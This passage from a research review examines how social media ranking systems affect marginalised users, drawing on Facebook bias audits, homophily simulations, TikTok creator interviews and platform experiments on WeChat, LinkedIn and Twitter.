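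The time pressure was also mild. Participants given 15 minutes in the first experiment used less than 6 on average, so a 5-minute limit can't have hurried everyone very much. Agan (2025) has since registered a larger trial, also called *Automating Automaticity*. It has two comparisons of 1,600 white men each, one with a 5-minute limit for the hurried group and one with a 1-minute limit. The registration, last updated in July 2025, includes no results.

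In a third experiment, the researchers tested how people choose from an already biased list. Another 757 white men, all in a hurry, saw the films either in random order or in an order set by an algorithm that ranked own-group recommenders about 8 places higher. The men's preference for own-group recommenders was under 1 point with the random order and about 4 points with the algorithm's. The researchers call this a "double penalty" because people see fewer out-group posts and are also less likely to choose the ones they see. If a platform trained its system on these choices, the bias could grow with each round of training.

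Facebook shows hints of the same pattern. Authors from users' own group wrote 44.7% of the posts users most wanted to see and 50.5% of the first ten posts in their feeds. Among a smaller set of users, they wrote 59.9% of the last ten posts those users had reacted to or commented on. This is weak evidence, partly because the posts users had reacted to were not necessarily among those they rated.

If hurry causes the bias, a platform could correct for it by comparing quick actions with slow ones. In the worked example, the out-group post had a 0.67 chance of a hurried click and a 0.71 chance of a careful one. If the platform knew that the careful action carried a third of the bias, it could extrapolate to zero bias and recover the own-group figure of 0.73. Survey answers could replace the careful action. Agan and colleagues point out that the platform wouldn't need to know anyone's race or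 religion, because it could look for any kind of post on which quick and slow responses differ. However, these responses can also differ for reasons other than bias; for example, many people who comment on news of a death would never "like" it.

### Whether users hid their preferences

The audits depend on users having rated posts honestly. If users overrated posts by people of other races out of politeness, a feed that followed their real wishes would look biased. Agan and colleagues doubt that this happened. They asked 50 users what they thought the study was about, and none mentioned race. Ratings of own-group and out-group posts were also very similar, and they argue that to fake this, a user would have had to keep a running tally across 60 posts. They add that politeness should also have distorted the results for suggested friends, where they found no bias.

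The argument from suggested friends is weak because users rated those people for familiarity and had little reason to lie about whether they recognised someone. Users also wouldn't need to keep a tally to be polite. A white user telling a stranger on a video call how much she wants to see a Black friend's post could add a point each time without thinking about it.

The size of the gap is better evidence against misreporting. Misreporting could explain the whole gap only if users overrated out-group posts by about 0.7 SD relative to own-group posts, more than a point on the seven-point scale. Less exaggeration would be enough if users rated carelessly, because careless ratings make real preferences seem to matter less to the ranking than they do. Still, politeness probably explains only part of the gap.

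Family ties are another possible explanation, since relatives usually share a user's race and Facebook may give their posts priority. The researchers asked 120 users how they knew each author. Among authors who weren't relatives, those of the user's own race still ranked 1.16 places higher. The researchers don't report a similar check for close friends, whose posts a ranking system might also favour.

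### The age of the audits

The researchers collected their data between March and October 2020, when friends' posts made up far more of Facebook's feed than the one-fifth they make up in the United States today. The National Bureau of Economic Research released the study as a working paper in 2023, and nobody seems to have repeated the audit on the present feed. The bias may have disappeared since. If it persists among friends' posts, each lost place could matter more, because when only one post in five comes from a friend, a post ranked behind one more friend's post appears about five posts later.

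Newer audits address different questions. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) found racial discrimination in Meta's delivery of education ads, so racial bias in the company's systems did not end in 2020. But delivering an ad is a different task from ranking a friend's post. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compares X's feeds for left-leaning and right-leaning users, which provides little evidence about race or religion. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) examines which accounts gained visibility on Twitter before it became X.

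### Minority size and homophily

A ranking can disadvantage a minority even if it doesn't use clicks. Platforms also rank accounts by their position in the network, for example when they suggest whom to follow. These rankings depend heavily on homophily, the tendency to link to similar people.

Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms*, studied PageRank, which ranks an account highly if other highly ranked accounts link to it, and Who-to-Follow, a system for recommending accounts. They tested both on artificial networks of 2,000 accounts. In these networks, the chance that user i follows account j is proportional to

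h × k

where k is the number of followers j already has, and h depends on whether i and j belong to the same group. A homophily of 0.5 means that users have no preference between the groups. If the majority's homophily is 0.8, h is 0.8 when a majority user considers another majority account and 0.2 when she considers a minority account. A minority account then needs 40 followers to attract her as strongly as a majority account with 10. Since popular accounts also gain followers faster, the handicap feeds on itself.

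A ranking counts as fair in this study if the minority's share of the top places matches its share of the network. When the minority made up 10% of accounts, PageRank under-represented it if the majority's homophily was at least 0.7 and no lower than the minority's. A minority that was under-represented in the top 5% was usually still under-represented in the top 80%. The majority's homophily was the best predictor of unfairness, much better than the minority's homophily or size. When users followed popular accounts without regard to group, PageRank's scores were moderately unequal, but the minority received its fair share of top places. It received more than its share when majority users preferred to follow minority accounts.

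Espín-Noboa and colleagues suggest that when majority users tend to link to one another, minority users can gain visibility by doing so even more, or by following more accounts. Either approach would leave the disadvantaged group to correct the imbalance. Linking more to one another could also cut minority users off from outsiders they would like to meet.

The model gives every member of a group the same homophily and allows only one trait at a time, so it can't represent someone who is both Black and disabled. The researchers also examined four real networks, but the minorities in them were papers in one branch of physics, hateful Twitter users, left-leaning blogs and female politicians on Wikipedia. Only the women resemble a marginalised group, and none of the four is a network of friends.

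*Visibility of minorities in social networks* (2017) had already shown, in a simpler simulation, that a minority's visibility depends on its size and on homophily. *Link recommendations* (2022) simulated five ways of suggesting new links in networks where the minority made up 30% of accounts. The effect on the minority's share of the top 10% varied with the algorithm and with how homophilic the network already was, so there is no general answer to whether suggesting new contacts helps minorities. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also reports this variation.

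Research on feeds often leaves out homophily, the preference for similar people. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* acknowledges this gap in its own model, since homophily can reduce minorities' visibility. Bartley, Burghardt and Lerman (2024), in *Bias Reduction in Social Networks through Agent-Based Simulations*, include homophily only in what users like. Their simulated users like a post 20% of the time if the author shares their label and 5% otherwise. Two machine-learning rankers showed users too few posts by people with the labelled trait, while a random order produced little bias. But the simulation assigns the trait at random, so people who share it don't cluster as members of an ethnic or religious minority often do.

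### A simulated feed of followed accounts

*Authenticity and exclusion* (Akpinar and Fazelpour, 2024) simulates a feed that contains only posts from followed accounts. Its users are 1,000 academics, 20% of whom belong to a minority. They all post about work, which interests both groups equally, and about two other subjects, each of which appeals mainly to one group. The ranking, which resembles part of Twitter's published code, averages a user's interest in the topic with the strength of their tie to the author. That strength depends largely on how often the user has interacted with the author's posts. In a homophilic network, the ranking recommended minority users' posts about work 72% as often as majority users' posts about work.

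Most of this shortfall comes from the follower network. In the simulation, a minority user has about 180 followers and a majority user about 340. Even a random order would show minority users' posts about 75% as often as majority users' posts, so the ranking lowers the total only slightly. The ranking has a much larger effect on who sees the posts. Majority users make up 45% of a minority user's followers, but they would account for about 30% of the views of that user's posts with a random order and account for 15% with the ranking.

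This happens through a feedback loop. Suppose a majority user skips a minority colleague's posts about a television series that doesn't interest her. The system records a weaker tie between them and shows her fewer of the colleague's posts about anything, including work, so she has fewer chances to respond to them. Minority users whose interests resembled the majority's reached more majority users, which gives other minority users a reason to hide what they care about.

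The ranking also separated the groups on the subject that mattered most to the minority. Minority users wrote about half of the posts on that subject, but their posts made up only 5% of those the ranking showed to majority users and 87% of those it showed to minority users. This could benefit a minority that wants a place to talk among its own members, but it would badly serve one that wants others to hear its account of its own experience.

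This loop could also help explain the Facebook audits. A white user may want to see a Black friend's holiday photos but rarely see them because she has scrolled past his posts about music. This could happen without any prejudice, hurried or otherwise. The loop would also fit the lack of bias in suggested friends, since users have usually interacted little with people they haven't yet befriended. The audits can't distinguish this explanation from the one based on hurried clicks, and the two need different remedies. Giving more weight to careful actions would reduce the influence of snap judgements, but the system could still hide the holiday photos if the user had thought carefully before skipping the posts about music.

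## TikTok's For You page and being shown to strangers

Ranking friends' posts more fairly does little for someone who has few friends on a platform, or none who share her situation. TikTok's For You page, the video feed that opens with the app, depends much less on whom people know. It shows mostly recommended posts, and people who want to see only accounts they follow have to switch to the Following tab. Instagram's users protested against this model in 2022. Ibrahim and Girmay explain in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) that follower counts are a poor guide to reach because most views come from people who don't follow the author.

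The accounts a user follows still affect the page. *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (2022) found that following a creator changed the recommendations more than watching certain videos for longer did, and that liking videos changed them least. This may no longer hold, since *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that audits of the platform are hard to reproduce and soon go out of date.

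### An audience and people like oneself

On TikTok, a creator can find an audience before gaining any followers. "Anyone can go viral overnight", the comedian Darius Scott told Harris, Johnson and colleagues (2023), who interviewed 12 Black creators for *Honestly, I Think TikTok has a Vendetta Against Black Creators*. The creators were aged 18 to 32 and had 5,300 to 513,000 followers.

TikTok's For You page can show viewers people they would never have found through their own contacts. Simpson and Semaan (2021) interviewed 16 LGBTQ+ users for *For You, or For"You"?* and found that the page both affirmed and violated their identities. CU Boulder's *CMCI researchers dive into ‘dual experience’ of LGBTQ users on TikTok* describes a second paper, apparently based on the same interviews. One participant had struggled with being bisexual and found validation among TikTok's LGBTQ+ users. Other people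 say the page revealed their sexuality to them, as Ellie House said of Netflix and Spotify. Heggestad objects in *Coming Out through Algorithms* that such stories emphasise the technology and overlook everything else that contributed.

The evidence on wellbeing is thin. The Trevor Project, an American charity for LGBTQ+ young people, identified TikTok as the platform where they felt most "safe and understood", according to News Is Out (2024). The same article cites a 2022 review which found that social media may support these young people's mental health, but that the evidence was weak and the samples were small. The Trevor Project's finding also doesn't show that TikTok's recommendations are the reason they feel safer there, since a teenager might feel safe on TikTok because her parents use Facebook instead.

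Users of colour also report seeing people like themselves. Dai, Hajiyeva and colleagues interviewed ten of them, aged 19 to 27, for *Taming TikTok*, a 2025 pilot study in the journal *Information Research*. Nine said the page showed them people of colour, and seven said it showed them videos relevant to their culture. Six had also seen discriminatory or stereotyping videos. The researchers recruited through the Instagram and Slack channels of a student research programme, so their participants probably knew more about technology than most users.

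Lutz and Aragon (2024), in *We're not all construction workers*, surveyed 59 Latino users in the United States and interviewed 19. These users worked to build feeds that affirmed their identity, and often succeeded. But the study included only people who already saw Latino content on their For You page, so we can't use it to estimate how many Latino users never find any.

Some of these encounters lead to lasting relationships. For *Why Can’t Black Women Just Be?*, Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten Black women and non-binary creators in the United States. One called her followers "my little family", and another measured her success by the relationships she formed, including with followers who asked her for advice on applying to graduate school. Recommendations can help bring a community together by introducing people who then keep in touch through follows and comments.

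### Narrow versions of an identity

The page can also match videos to a user's identity too crudely. A Black college student in Simpson and Semaan's research reached gay TikTok but found it was "basically white, gay TikTok", Simpson told CU Boulder. An Indigenous participant enjoyed videos by people from tribal communities, but following those creators also brought her videos by people appropriating her culture. Participants never relaxed because they felt that one stray click, or a few seconds too long on the wrong video, could change everything they saw.

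Lutz and Aragon call a related problem "algorithmic identity compression", in which a system simplifies and merges overlapping identities until important cultural detail is lost. Violent videos, stereotypes and wrong assumptions about language interrupted their participants' feeds. "Latino" covers people from 33 countries, including more than 200 million Portuguese speakers, so a system that treats it as one interest will often be wrong.

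As on Facebook, a system that learns from the majority's behaviour can misjudge a minority. When a new Black viewer watches gay videos, the system may start by showing her whatever white viewers tend to finish. She can correct it only by reacting to videos by Black gay creators, and it may show her very few. Deliberate effort can help. After Harris and colleagues searched for hashtags and sounds popular with Black creators, their research account's For You page showed more Black creators.

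Creators notice this narrowing too. Several of those who spoke to Williams and colleagues believed their videos did better when they wore wigs, straight hair or false lashes. A non-binary creator, who presents more androgynously offline, "played up" femininity because those videos seemed to reach more people. Viewers' tastes could explain this, with the ranking only reflecting them. Either way, creators who see the pattern in their view counts have a reason to conform, which leaves viewers with even less variety.

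Some of the ten creators used #BlackGirlTikTok or #BlackTikTok to find a Black audience. Others avoided such tags because they feared restrictions or wanted everyone to see their videos. We can't infer from this study how common these experiences are, because the researchers chose the ten from 30 applicants and turned away people who had not experienced "shadowbanning" (the hidden suppression of posts) or had only recently started making videos.

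### Hostile visibility

A creator who goes by @DonnellWrites told Harris and colleagues that when his videos about Black Lives Matter did well, it was because they had reached "the wrong people". Racists filled the comments under a video about Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man, and some defended his killing. @DonnellWrites believed that their comments spread the video to more people. The scoring formula shows how this hostile visibility could arise. With the invented weights used earlier (1 for a like, 8 for a comment and 4 for a long view), the video might score as follows for two strangers.

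| Invented viewer | P(like) | P(comment) | P(long view) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.16 + 1.20 = 1.56 |
| Hostile | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.00 + 1.20 + 1.40 = 2.60 |

The video scores higher for the hostile viewer, who will never like it, so it will tend to appear higher in his feed. A penalty for predicted reports might help, though it would do little about people who jeer without reporting. If the platform subtracted 100 times the probability of a report, and the hostile viewer had a 1% chance of reporting the video, it would score 1.60 for him, still just above the sympathetic viewer's 1.56. At 2% it would score 0.60.

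Ranking isn't the only cause of harassment. @DonnellWrites also blamed Libs of TikTok, a Twitter account that reposted Black creators' videos to an audience that then harassed the creators. Several creators said TikTok policed their videos strictly but left them to deal with hateful comments themselves.

TikTok had responded to such complaints in June 2020 with a message to its Black users. It apologised to those who had felt "unsafe, unsupported, or suppressed" and promised better moderation and appeals, a creator diversity council and a portal for creators. Harris and colleagues did their interviews two years later and heard many of the same complaints.

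The term "hostile visibility" comes from an article about Instagram in India. For a small test in May 2025, its author opened three anonymous accounts with no followers and used them to engage only with 12 creators who posted about caste discrimination, the constitution and gender justice. Some were Dalits, whom the caste system places at the bottom, and others were Adivasis, members of India's Indigenous peoples. The author liked 15 to 20 of each creator's Reels and spent about 20 minutes a day scrolling through Instagram's suggestions.

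Hostile Reels were rare at first. By the third day they made up more than a third of the suggestions on all three accounts, and by the fifth they dominated. Some mocked reservation, India's system of affirmative action, as reverse discrimination. Others suggested that people had staged or exaggerated caste violence, and some promoted men's rights propaganda aimed at Dalit women.

One author ran this test with three accounts over five days and no comparison account. Most social media users in India are men, so a new account that liked only cricket videos might also have received more men's rights Reels by the fifth day. The author also decided which Reels were hostile, and may have lingered on them while doing so, which Instagram could have counted as interest. Finally, the test measured only what viewers of anti-caste posts receive, whereas hostile visibility concerns who receives the anti-caste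 posts. The two may be connected, because a system that matches posts by subject, regardless of their attitude, would send casteist Reels to Dalit viewers and Dalit creators' Reels to casteists.

Aleena, a Dalit poet from Kerala, had 500 followers when a Reel of her poem about caste got more than 300,000 views and thousands of hateful comments. She now withholds her full name and home town and doesn't post her location in real time. An artist known as The Big Fat Bao says their reach instead falls with every post about caste or gender, so they send such posts to 100 or 200 people by hand and ask them to share. The article quotes no reply from Meta to either creator.

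*Characterizing Network Structure of Anti-Trans Actors on TikTok* (2025) summarises research by Michael Ann DeVito of Northeastern University, who found that transfeminine creators on TikTok likewise knew that promotion by the algorithm brought both more opportunity and more risk of attack. They used strategies she calls "algorithmic trapdoors" to reduce the risk. The same paper notes that anti-trans users have a motive to report queer videos falsely, because they hope to train the ranking system against those videos.

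How often a creator is reported can depend on who sees their videos. A Black cosplayer told Williams and colleagues that viewers of her family-friendly account, about three-quarters of them white women, kept reporting her for nudity. The mostly male audience of her adult account reported her less, although the videos there were more sexual.

### Disclosure to family and colleagues

The For You page can show a post to people its author knows as well as to strangers. Dai and colleagues found that three of their ten participants saw videos from friends or acquaintances there, and four had noticed recommendations based on their location. If TikTok favours nearby viewers, a closeted teenager's video may be more likely to reach her classmates than if viewers were chosen at random.

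*Presenting the Self on Unstable Ground* (DeVito, 2020), a study of 25 LGBTQ+ users of several platforms, opens with an invented example of such exposure. A closeted transgender woman uses Facebook to keep in touch with both her queer friends and her religious family. She learns enough about the feed to keep the two groups apart, until Facebook changes its system and her grandmother sees a photo of her in a skirt, out with her girlfriend. The danger in this example comes from a feed that shows her posts to people she knows. A For You page might have been safer for the woman because it would not have favoured her grandmother as a viewer, but she would also have had less idea who would see her posts.

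The feed on a person's own phone can also reveal her identity. According to Harris and colleagues' summary of the research, LGBTQ+ users told Simpson and Semaan that they found it unsettling when the page detected an identity they had never stated. Anyone who glanced at the screen could draw the same conclusion. The risk is plausible, but these studies don't establish how often either kind of disclosure happens.

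### Beliefs about suppression

All 12 creators in the study by Harris and colleagues believed that TikTok filters out some people because of their identity. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (Williams, 2023) found similar frustration, but it is based on only about ten videos. Some of those creators blamed a "glitch" for their falling views and reassured others who had the same problem. *Black TikTok Creators Say Their Content Is Being Suppressed* (McCluskey, 2020), an article in TIME, reported that TikTok itself had attributed a problem with the view counts on certain hashtags to a "technical glitch".

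In a larger study, *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities*, Ungless, Markl and Ross (2024) surveyed 627 people in the UK who had posted on TikTok. About 13% said TikTok had removed a post of theirs, and 14% believed it had suppressed one.

| Ethnic group (respondents) | Reported removal | Reported suppression |
|---|---|---|
| White (511) | 12.3% | 12.5% |
| Asian (45) | 13.3% | 20% |
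| Black (45) | 11.1% | 20% |
| Multiple (21) | 28.6% | 33.3% |

White, Black and Asian respondents reported removal at similar rates, but Black and Asian respondents were more likely to suspect suppression. People usually know when a platform has removed a post, but they have to infer suppression, often from low views. The gap could mean that TikTok treats these groups worse in ways it doesn't announce, or that people with more experience of discrimination are quicker to suspect suppression. The groups are also small, and the 33.3% is seven people.

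The evidence is stronger for disabled users, who were more likely to report both removal and suppression, even after Ungless and colleagues accounted for how often they posted on controversial subjects. But marginalised users did not always fare worse. Straight men were more likely than straight women to report either problem, though men's higher rate of removals for offensive posts disappeared once the researchers accounted for how often they posted offensive content. Identity explained little of the variation in who reported removal or suppression.

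Some suspicion of TikTok is justified. In 2019 the German outlet Netzpolitik published leaked documents showing that moderators deliberately limited the reach of disabled people's videos. TikTok said it had abandoned the policy, though Ungless and colleagues cite later reporting that suggested the practice continued. *Censorship Chokepoints* (2025) cites a 2020 report by Ryan and colleagues, which found that TikTok suppressed LGBTQ+ hashtags in more than eight languages. These findings concern moderation rules and hashtags from several years ago, so they don't show whether today's ranking system gives Black or disabled creators less reach than others.

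### What audits have found

The most relevant recent audit, by Ibrahim and Girmay, compared political positions rather than identities. In April 2026 they recorded hourly view counts for 2,753 videos from 67 accounts that took opposing sides on Donald Trump, Israel and Palestine, or US immigration enforcement. When they treated each of the 556,946 hourly records as separate evidence, one side seemed to get much less reach, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10¹⁴⁰ times. When they used one figure per account, the gap disappeared.

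The first method is wrong to count each appearance of a video separately, because a typical video appears in the data 99 times. This is like tossing a coin once, writing down the result 99 times and concluding that the coin is biased. The side that looked suppressed also had larger accounts, and the researchers measured views per 1,000 followers, which can make a large account look suppressed. An account with a million followers and 500,000 views scores 500, while one with 10,000 followers and 20,000 views scores 2,000, so the first looks suppressed despite having 25 times as many views.

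Creators who diagnose their own suppression can make similar mistakes. In a US survey cited by Ibrahim and Girmay, 44% of users who suspected a shadowban looked for a drop in engagement, the most common method. But engagement can also drop because a subject has gone out of fashion or a video was dull. Kimmy, a Black creator who reviews books, had somewhat better evidence. She saw in TikTok's statistics that after she joined its payment scheme for creators, her views halved and came mostly from the Following tab. But she thought the scheme harmed creators "no matter what race" they were.

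The audit rules out moderate or large differences in reach between the political sides, but a small one could remain. There were too few videos about immigration enforcement to draw any conclusion about them. The audit also wasn't designed to detect whether TikTok demotes particular videos within an account, as many creators suspect it does when they mention race or sexuality.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable audit of TikTok by race, sexuality, gender identity or disability. Such an audit would need many accounts from each group, similar in size, language and subject, with each account counted once. If it measured only views, it would still count the videos that brought @DonnellWrites the most abuse as successes. To detect when videos are being shown to hostile viewers, researchers would need TikTok's own records of who saw each video and how they responded.

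## Friends against algorithms in experiments on WeChat, LinkedIn and Twitter

Outsiders who audit a feed can't change it, so they rarely learn what users would have done with a different one. A platform can find out by giving different feeds to randomly chosen users. WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, did this in January 2022 to compare articles that friends had endorsed with articles that an algorithm had picked. LinkedIn, Twitter and short-video platforms have run related experiments on how people who post respond when ranking changes the attention they get. None of the researchers set out to study marginalised users, though the WeChat results include a comparison of women and men.

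### Articles from friends and from an algorithm

Huang, Ji and Lin (2025), in *Algorithms vs. Peers*, analyse a two-week test on 2,141,267 users of Top Stories, WeChat's section for articles. WeChat split them at random into three groups of about 714,000. The first group got articles from an algorithm that aims to increase clicks, likes and return visits. The second got articles that their contacts had endorsed by tapping a "wow" button, newest first, and saw those contacts' names. The third also got articles their contacts had endorsed, but without the names. Comparing the first and third groups shows the effect of who picks the articles, and comparing the second and third shows the effect of knowing that a friend approved.

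Friends don't endorse enough articles to fill a feed, so WeChat filled the rest with articles from the algorithm. Judging by the numbers of observations in the study, friends supplied only about 12% of what the second and third groups saw. The test therefore compared an entirely algorithmic feed with two mostly algorithmic ones. Huang and colleagues argue that the true differences must be larger than the ones they measured. That is plausible, and the results were similar among users who were likely to have received friends' articles.

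The articles were also public ones rather than friends' own posts, so they were more like a stranger's post that a friend has liked. A user could learn from them what her friends were reading, but not that a friend had lost her job or needed a lift to hospital.

### What "novel" meant

WeChat sorts articles under 60 topic tags, such as education, religion and society. Huang and colleagues counted an article as novel for a user if she had not clicked on any article with the same tag in the previous month. The average user had clicked on 12.5 articles in that month.

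They also measured how much variety an article would add to a user's reading, using Shannon entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

Each p is the share of the user's clicks that went to one topic, and H is higher when she spreads her clicks more evenly. If she has clicked on nine sport articles and one religion article, H is 0.33. A click on another sport article would lower it to 0.30, a second religion article would raise it to 0.47, and a first health article would raise it to 0.60.

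Friends exposed users to slightly more novelty, as an article in either of the friends' groups was about 1.3% more likely to be on a new topic than one in the algorithm's group. But among the articles that people clicked on, novelty was 2.82% higher with the algorithm than with endorsements from friends whose names were hidden. Displaying the names raised novelty among clicked articles by only 0.68%. Variety followed the same pattern.

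Users in all three groups preferred familiar topics. When users saw friends' articles without names, the odds of a click (the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click) were about half as high for a new topic as for a familiar one. When the algorithm chose the articles, the odds were about 0.55 times as high. So the algorithm weakened this preference slightly, probably because it could pick the articles on a new topic that best suited each reader, whereas friends endorse what they like themselves.

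Huang and colleagues present this as evidence against the "filter bubble", the worry that algorithms confine people to what they already like. But the effects are small, and a new topic isn't the same as a new perspective. If a Muslim reader had clicked on an article about a Buddhist temple, the first article she ever saw by a Muslim writer would count as familiar, because both would be tagged "religion". The study therefore provides little evidence on whether an algorithm helps isolated people find others like themselves.

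The algorithm increased clicks on novel articles more among men than among women, while friends' names had more effect on women, older people and those with few contacts. But in every group, whether divided by sex, age or number of contacts, the algorithm's effect was at least as large as that of the names.

*AI versus Friends in Recommending Online Content*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that the algorithm led to more clicks and longer reading, while friends' recommendations led to more sharing and kept more users on the platform. Displaying friends' names contributed to the higher retention. On Instagram, by contrast, people were less likely to quit if they had Reels, which come mostly from strangers. The two results don't contradict each other, since Reels are videos and the experiment used articles, but a platform can't assume that recommended posts always keep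 more users.

### Measuring the effect on contacts

When a user shares an article, her contacts receive it. Ordinary randomised tests can miss such network effects, as in the example of Amina and Bilal, but they can also exaggerate an effect. *Network experimentation at scale* (Karrer, Shi and colleagues, 2020), a paper from Facebook, gives the example of a food delivery service that tests a way to make customers order faster. Those customers take the available drivers, so the other customers get worse service, and comparing the two groups exaggerates the benefit.

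An ordinary test can even get the sign of an effect wrong. If a change made the people who received it less active but led them to share so much that overall activity rose, the test would record the change as harmful.

One remedy is to randomise whole clusters of connected people. Facebook runs these tests alongside ordinary ones, and a difference between the results suggests that users are affecting one another. But people often have connections outside their cluster. According to *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (Saint-Jacques, Varshney and colleagues, 2019), splitting LinkedIn's network into 10,000 clusters of similar size would leave the average member with about 80% of their connections in other clusters.

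LinkedIn's solution is to use much smaller clusters, each made up of one central user and that user's contacts. A random draw decides whether all the contacts get the new feed or all of them keep the old one. To isolate the network effect, LinkedIn gives every central user the same feed and compares only the central users:

network effect = (average outcome when contacts have the new feed) − (average outcome when contacts have the old feed)

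Since the central users' own feeds all work the same way, any difference must come through their contacts. The method needs about 10 million people to obtain 200,000 central users. It also tends to understate the effect, because each person can belong to only one cluster, so some of a central user's contacts end up in other clusters. If 20% of her contacts do, and half of those have the new feed, the test compares people with 90% of their contacts on the new feed to people with 10%, instead of the ideal 100% and 0%.

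The first test that Saint-Jacques and colleagues describe involved a new feed that changed the mix of posts to encourage sharing. In an earlier, ordinary experiment, people who received this feed engaged 5% less but commented, liked and reshared 16% more. The cluster test used about 80,000 central users, who all kept the old feed. Those whose contacts had the new feed engaged 3.1% more than the rest (p = 0.03, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 3% of the time) and scrolled 2.9% more.

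If the two effects simply add up, giving everyone the new feed would lower engagement by about 1.9%. The gain through contacts would make up for roughly three-fifths of the direct loss, and an ordinary test would have missed most of that gain. Saint-Jacques and colleagues suggest that posts have more value when someone the user knows has passed them on. This may be right, but the central users may simply have had more to look at. LinkedIn is a network of professional contacts, and the researchers don't report results by race, gender or disability.

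The method would work poorly for the tightly connected groups in which network effects may matter most. Suppose 30 deaf engineers are all connected to one another. If LinkedIn picks one of them as a central user and puts the other 29 in her cluster, none of the 29 can be a central user, so the whole community counts as a single observation. The clusters also go out of date within about a month, so the method is unsuitable for detecting a community that drifts apart over a year.

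### How attention changes posting

LinkedIn also tried moving attention from people whose posts got many reactions to people whose posts got few. Across both groups, the chance of posting something new rose by 0.3% and the chance of liking a post rose by 1%, but the evidence for both increases is weak (p = 0.09).

Twitter ran a much larger experiment in September 2021. Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak (2026), in *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?*, compare about 1.6 million users whose tweets Twitter boosted for two weeks with 3.2 million whose tweets it ranked as usual. The boost multiplied a tweet's predicted engagement score by 16. Users didn't know about it and could see only the reactions they received. The table shows what they did in the two weeks after the boost ended.

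| Average per user | Without boost | Increase with boost |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on Twitter | 589 | 6.0 |
| Tweets written | 38.3 | 0.7 |
| Likes given | 145.3 | 2.4 |
| All reactions given to others | 193.1 | 3.6 |

These increases are only between 1% and 2%, although the boost was very large. During the two-week boost, the average number of likes, retweets and replies a user received rose from 269 to 724, but the median was 8 in both groups, so a small number of users got far more attention while the typical user got hardly any more. This may be because a higher score helps a tweet only in feeds where the system has already picked it as a candidate, and a small account's tweets are candidates in few feeds.

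The researchers' preferred estimate is that one extra reaction led the average user to spend about 8 seconds longer on Twitter, while the most responsive 1% spent over two minutes longer. These people tended to have older accounts and more connections, and to use Twitter less regularly. An extra reaction also led the average user to write 0.042 more tweets and give 0.1 more reactions to other people. At that rate, 100 reactions would lead to ten more, then one more, for a total of about 111, so what Mummalaneni and colleagues call a "virtuous cycle" soon fades.

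Even these figures may be too high. A simpler statistical method gives less than one second and 0.0015 tweets per reaction. The researchers prefer the larger estimates because their method allows for differences in how users respond to reactions and in how many they gain from the boost. But the two methods' estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, so it's safer to trust the direction of the effect than its size.

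The experiment doesn't show what would happen if Twitter boosted everyone, since multiplying every score by 16 would leave the order of every feed unchanged. Moving one user's posts up moves other users' posts down, and those losses were hard to notice here only because the boosted users made up about 0.8% of active users. The experiment also left out anyone who didn't tweet during the two weeks of the boost, so it doesn't show whether attention would bring back people who had already stopped posting.

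### What people see can change how much they post

What appears in people's feeds may also affect how much they post. *The Impact of Recommender Systems on Content Consumption and Production* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues) reports a January 2021 test on a large, unnamed video platform. For eight days, the platform stopped recommending a random 15% of its most popular creators to some users. The researchers analysed 100,000 people, about 65% of them women, who had watched and uploaded videos in the previous month.

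The creators recommended to treated users were on average about 26% less popular than those recommended to other users. Treated users watched 1.34% less video and uploaded 2.71% more videos. They didn't gain more followers, and their videos didn't receive significantly more engagement, so greater attention probably doesn't explain the extra uploads.

Zeng and colleagues offer two explanations that they can't separate. People who spend less time watching may have more time to make videos, or people who see less popular creators may feel that they have a chance of being recommended too. If the second explanation is right, a feed with more posts from ordinary people might encourage others to post. But both groups in this test got recommended videos, so the test compared more popular strangers with less popular ones and didn't directly measure the effect of seeing friends' posts.

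In *Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, Hu, Huang and Zhang studied creators with fewer than 1,000 followers, who made up about 99% of all creators on a short-video platform in Asia. In one of two experiments in 2022, the platform gave some of these creators about 3.7 times as much exposure as the others. Those with more exposure uploaded 5.87% more videos, and the researchers found no loss of quality. The effect was weaker for small creators who had fewer views to begin with.

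In the other experiment, the platform removed half of small creators' videos from those it could recommend to some viewers. According to CUHK Business School, there were about 4.5 million treated viewers and 9.1 million others. Average watching time rose by 0.33%. It rose among less active viewers but fell among the most active, who seemed to value variety more. A platform that looked only at the average would decide to show fewer small creators, even though the change made the feed worse for its most active viewers.

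### Whether ranking teaches people what to post

Clementson argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026) that research on feeds concentrates too much on how they change readers. In his account, a ranking system spreads some messages further than others, people who post learn which ones spread, and the supply of posts gradually changes. A short experiment could then find little effect on readers even if the ranking had large effects in the long run, because when a platform changes a few users' feeds for a few weeks, everyone else has the same reasons to post as before.

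There is some evidence for each step. Ceylan and Wood (2026), in *From Likes to Trusts*, describe likes and comments as rewards that drive posting, and note that teenagers and young adults often delete posts that get too few positive reactions. *The Ranking Effect (2025)* cites Gurjar and colleagues, who found that users who suddenly became popular posted more often and made their posts more like the ones that had brought them attention. Similarly, the TikTok creators who wore wigs or "played up" femininity said they did so because those videos seemed to reach more people.

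The experiments support only part of the argument. They show that attention makes people post slightly more, but the main results from Twitter and the video platforms cover how many posts people made and how well those posts did, not their subject or tone. The evidence that people change what they post comes from creators' own reports and from users whose popularity wasn't randomly assigned. Some of these people might have changed anyway, for instance because they had found a subject they enjoyed.

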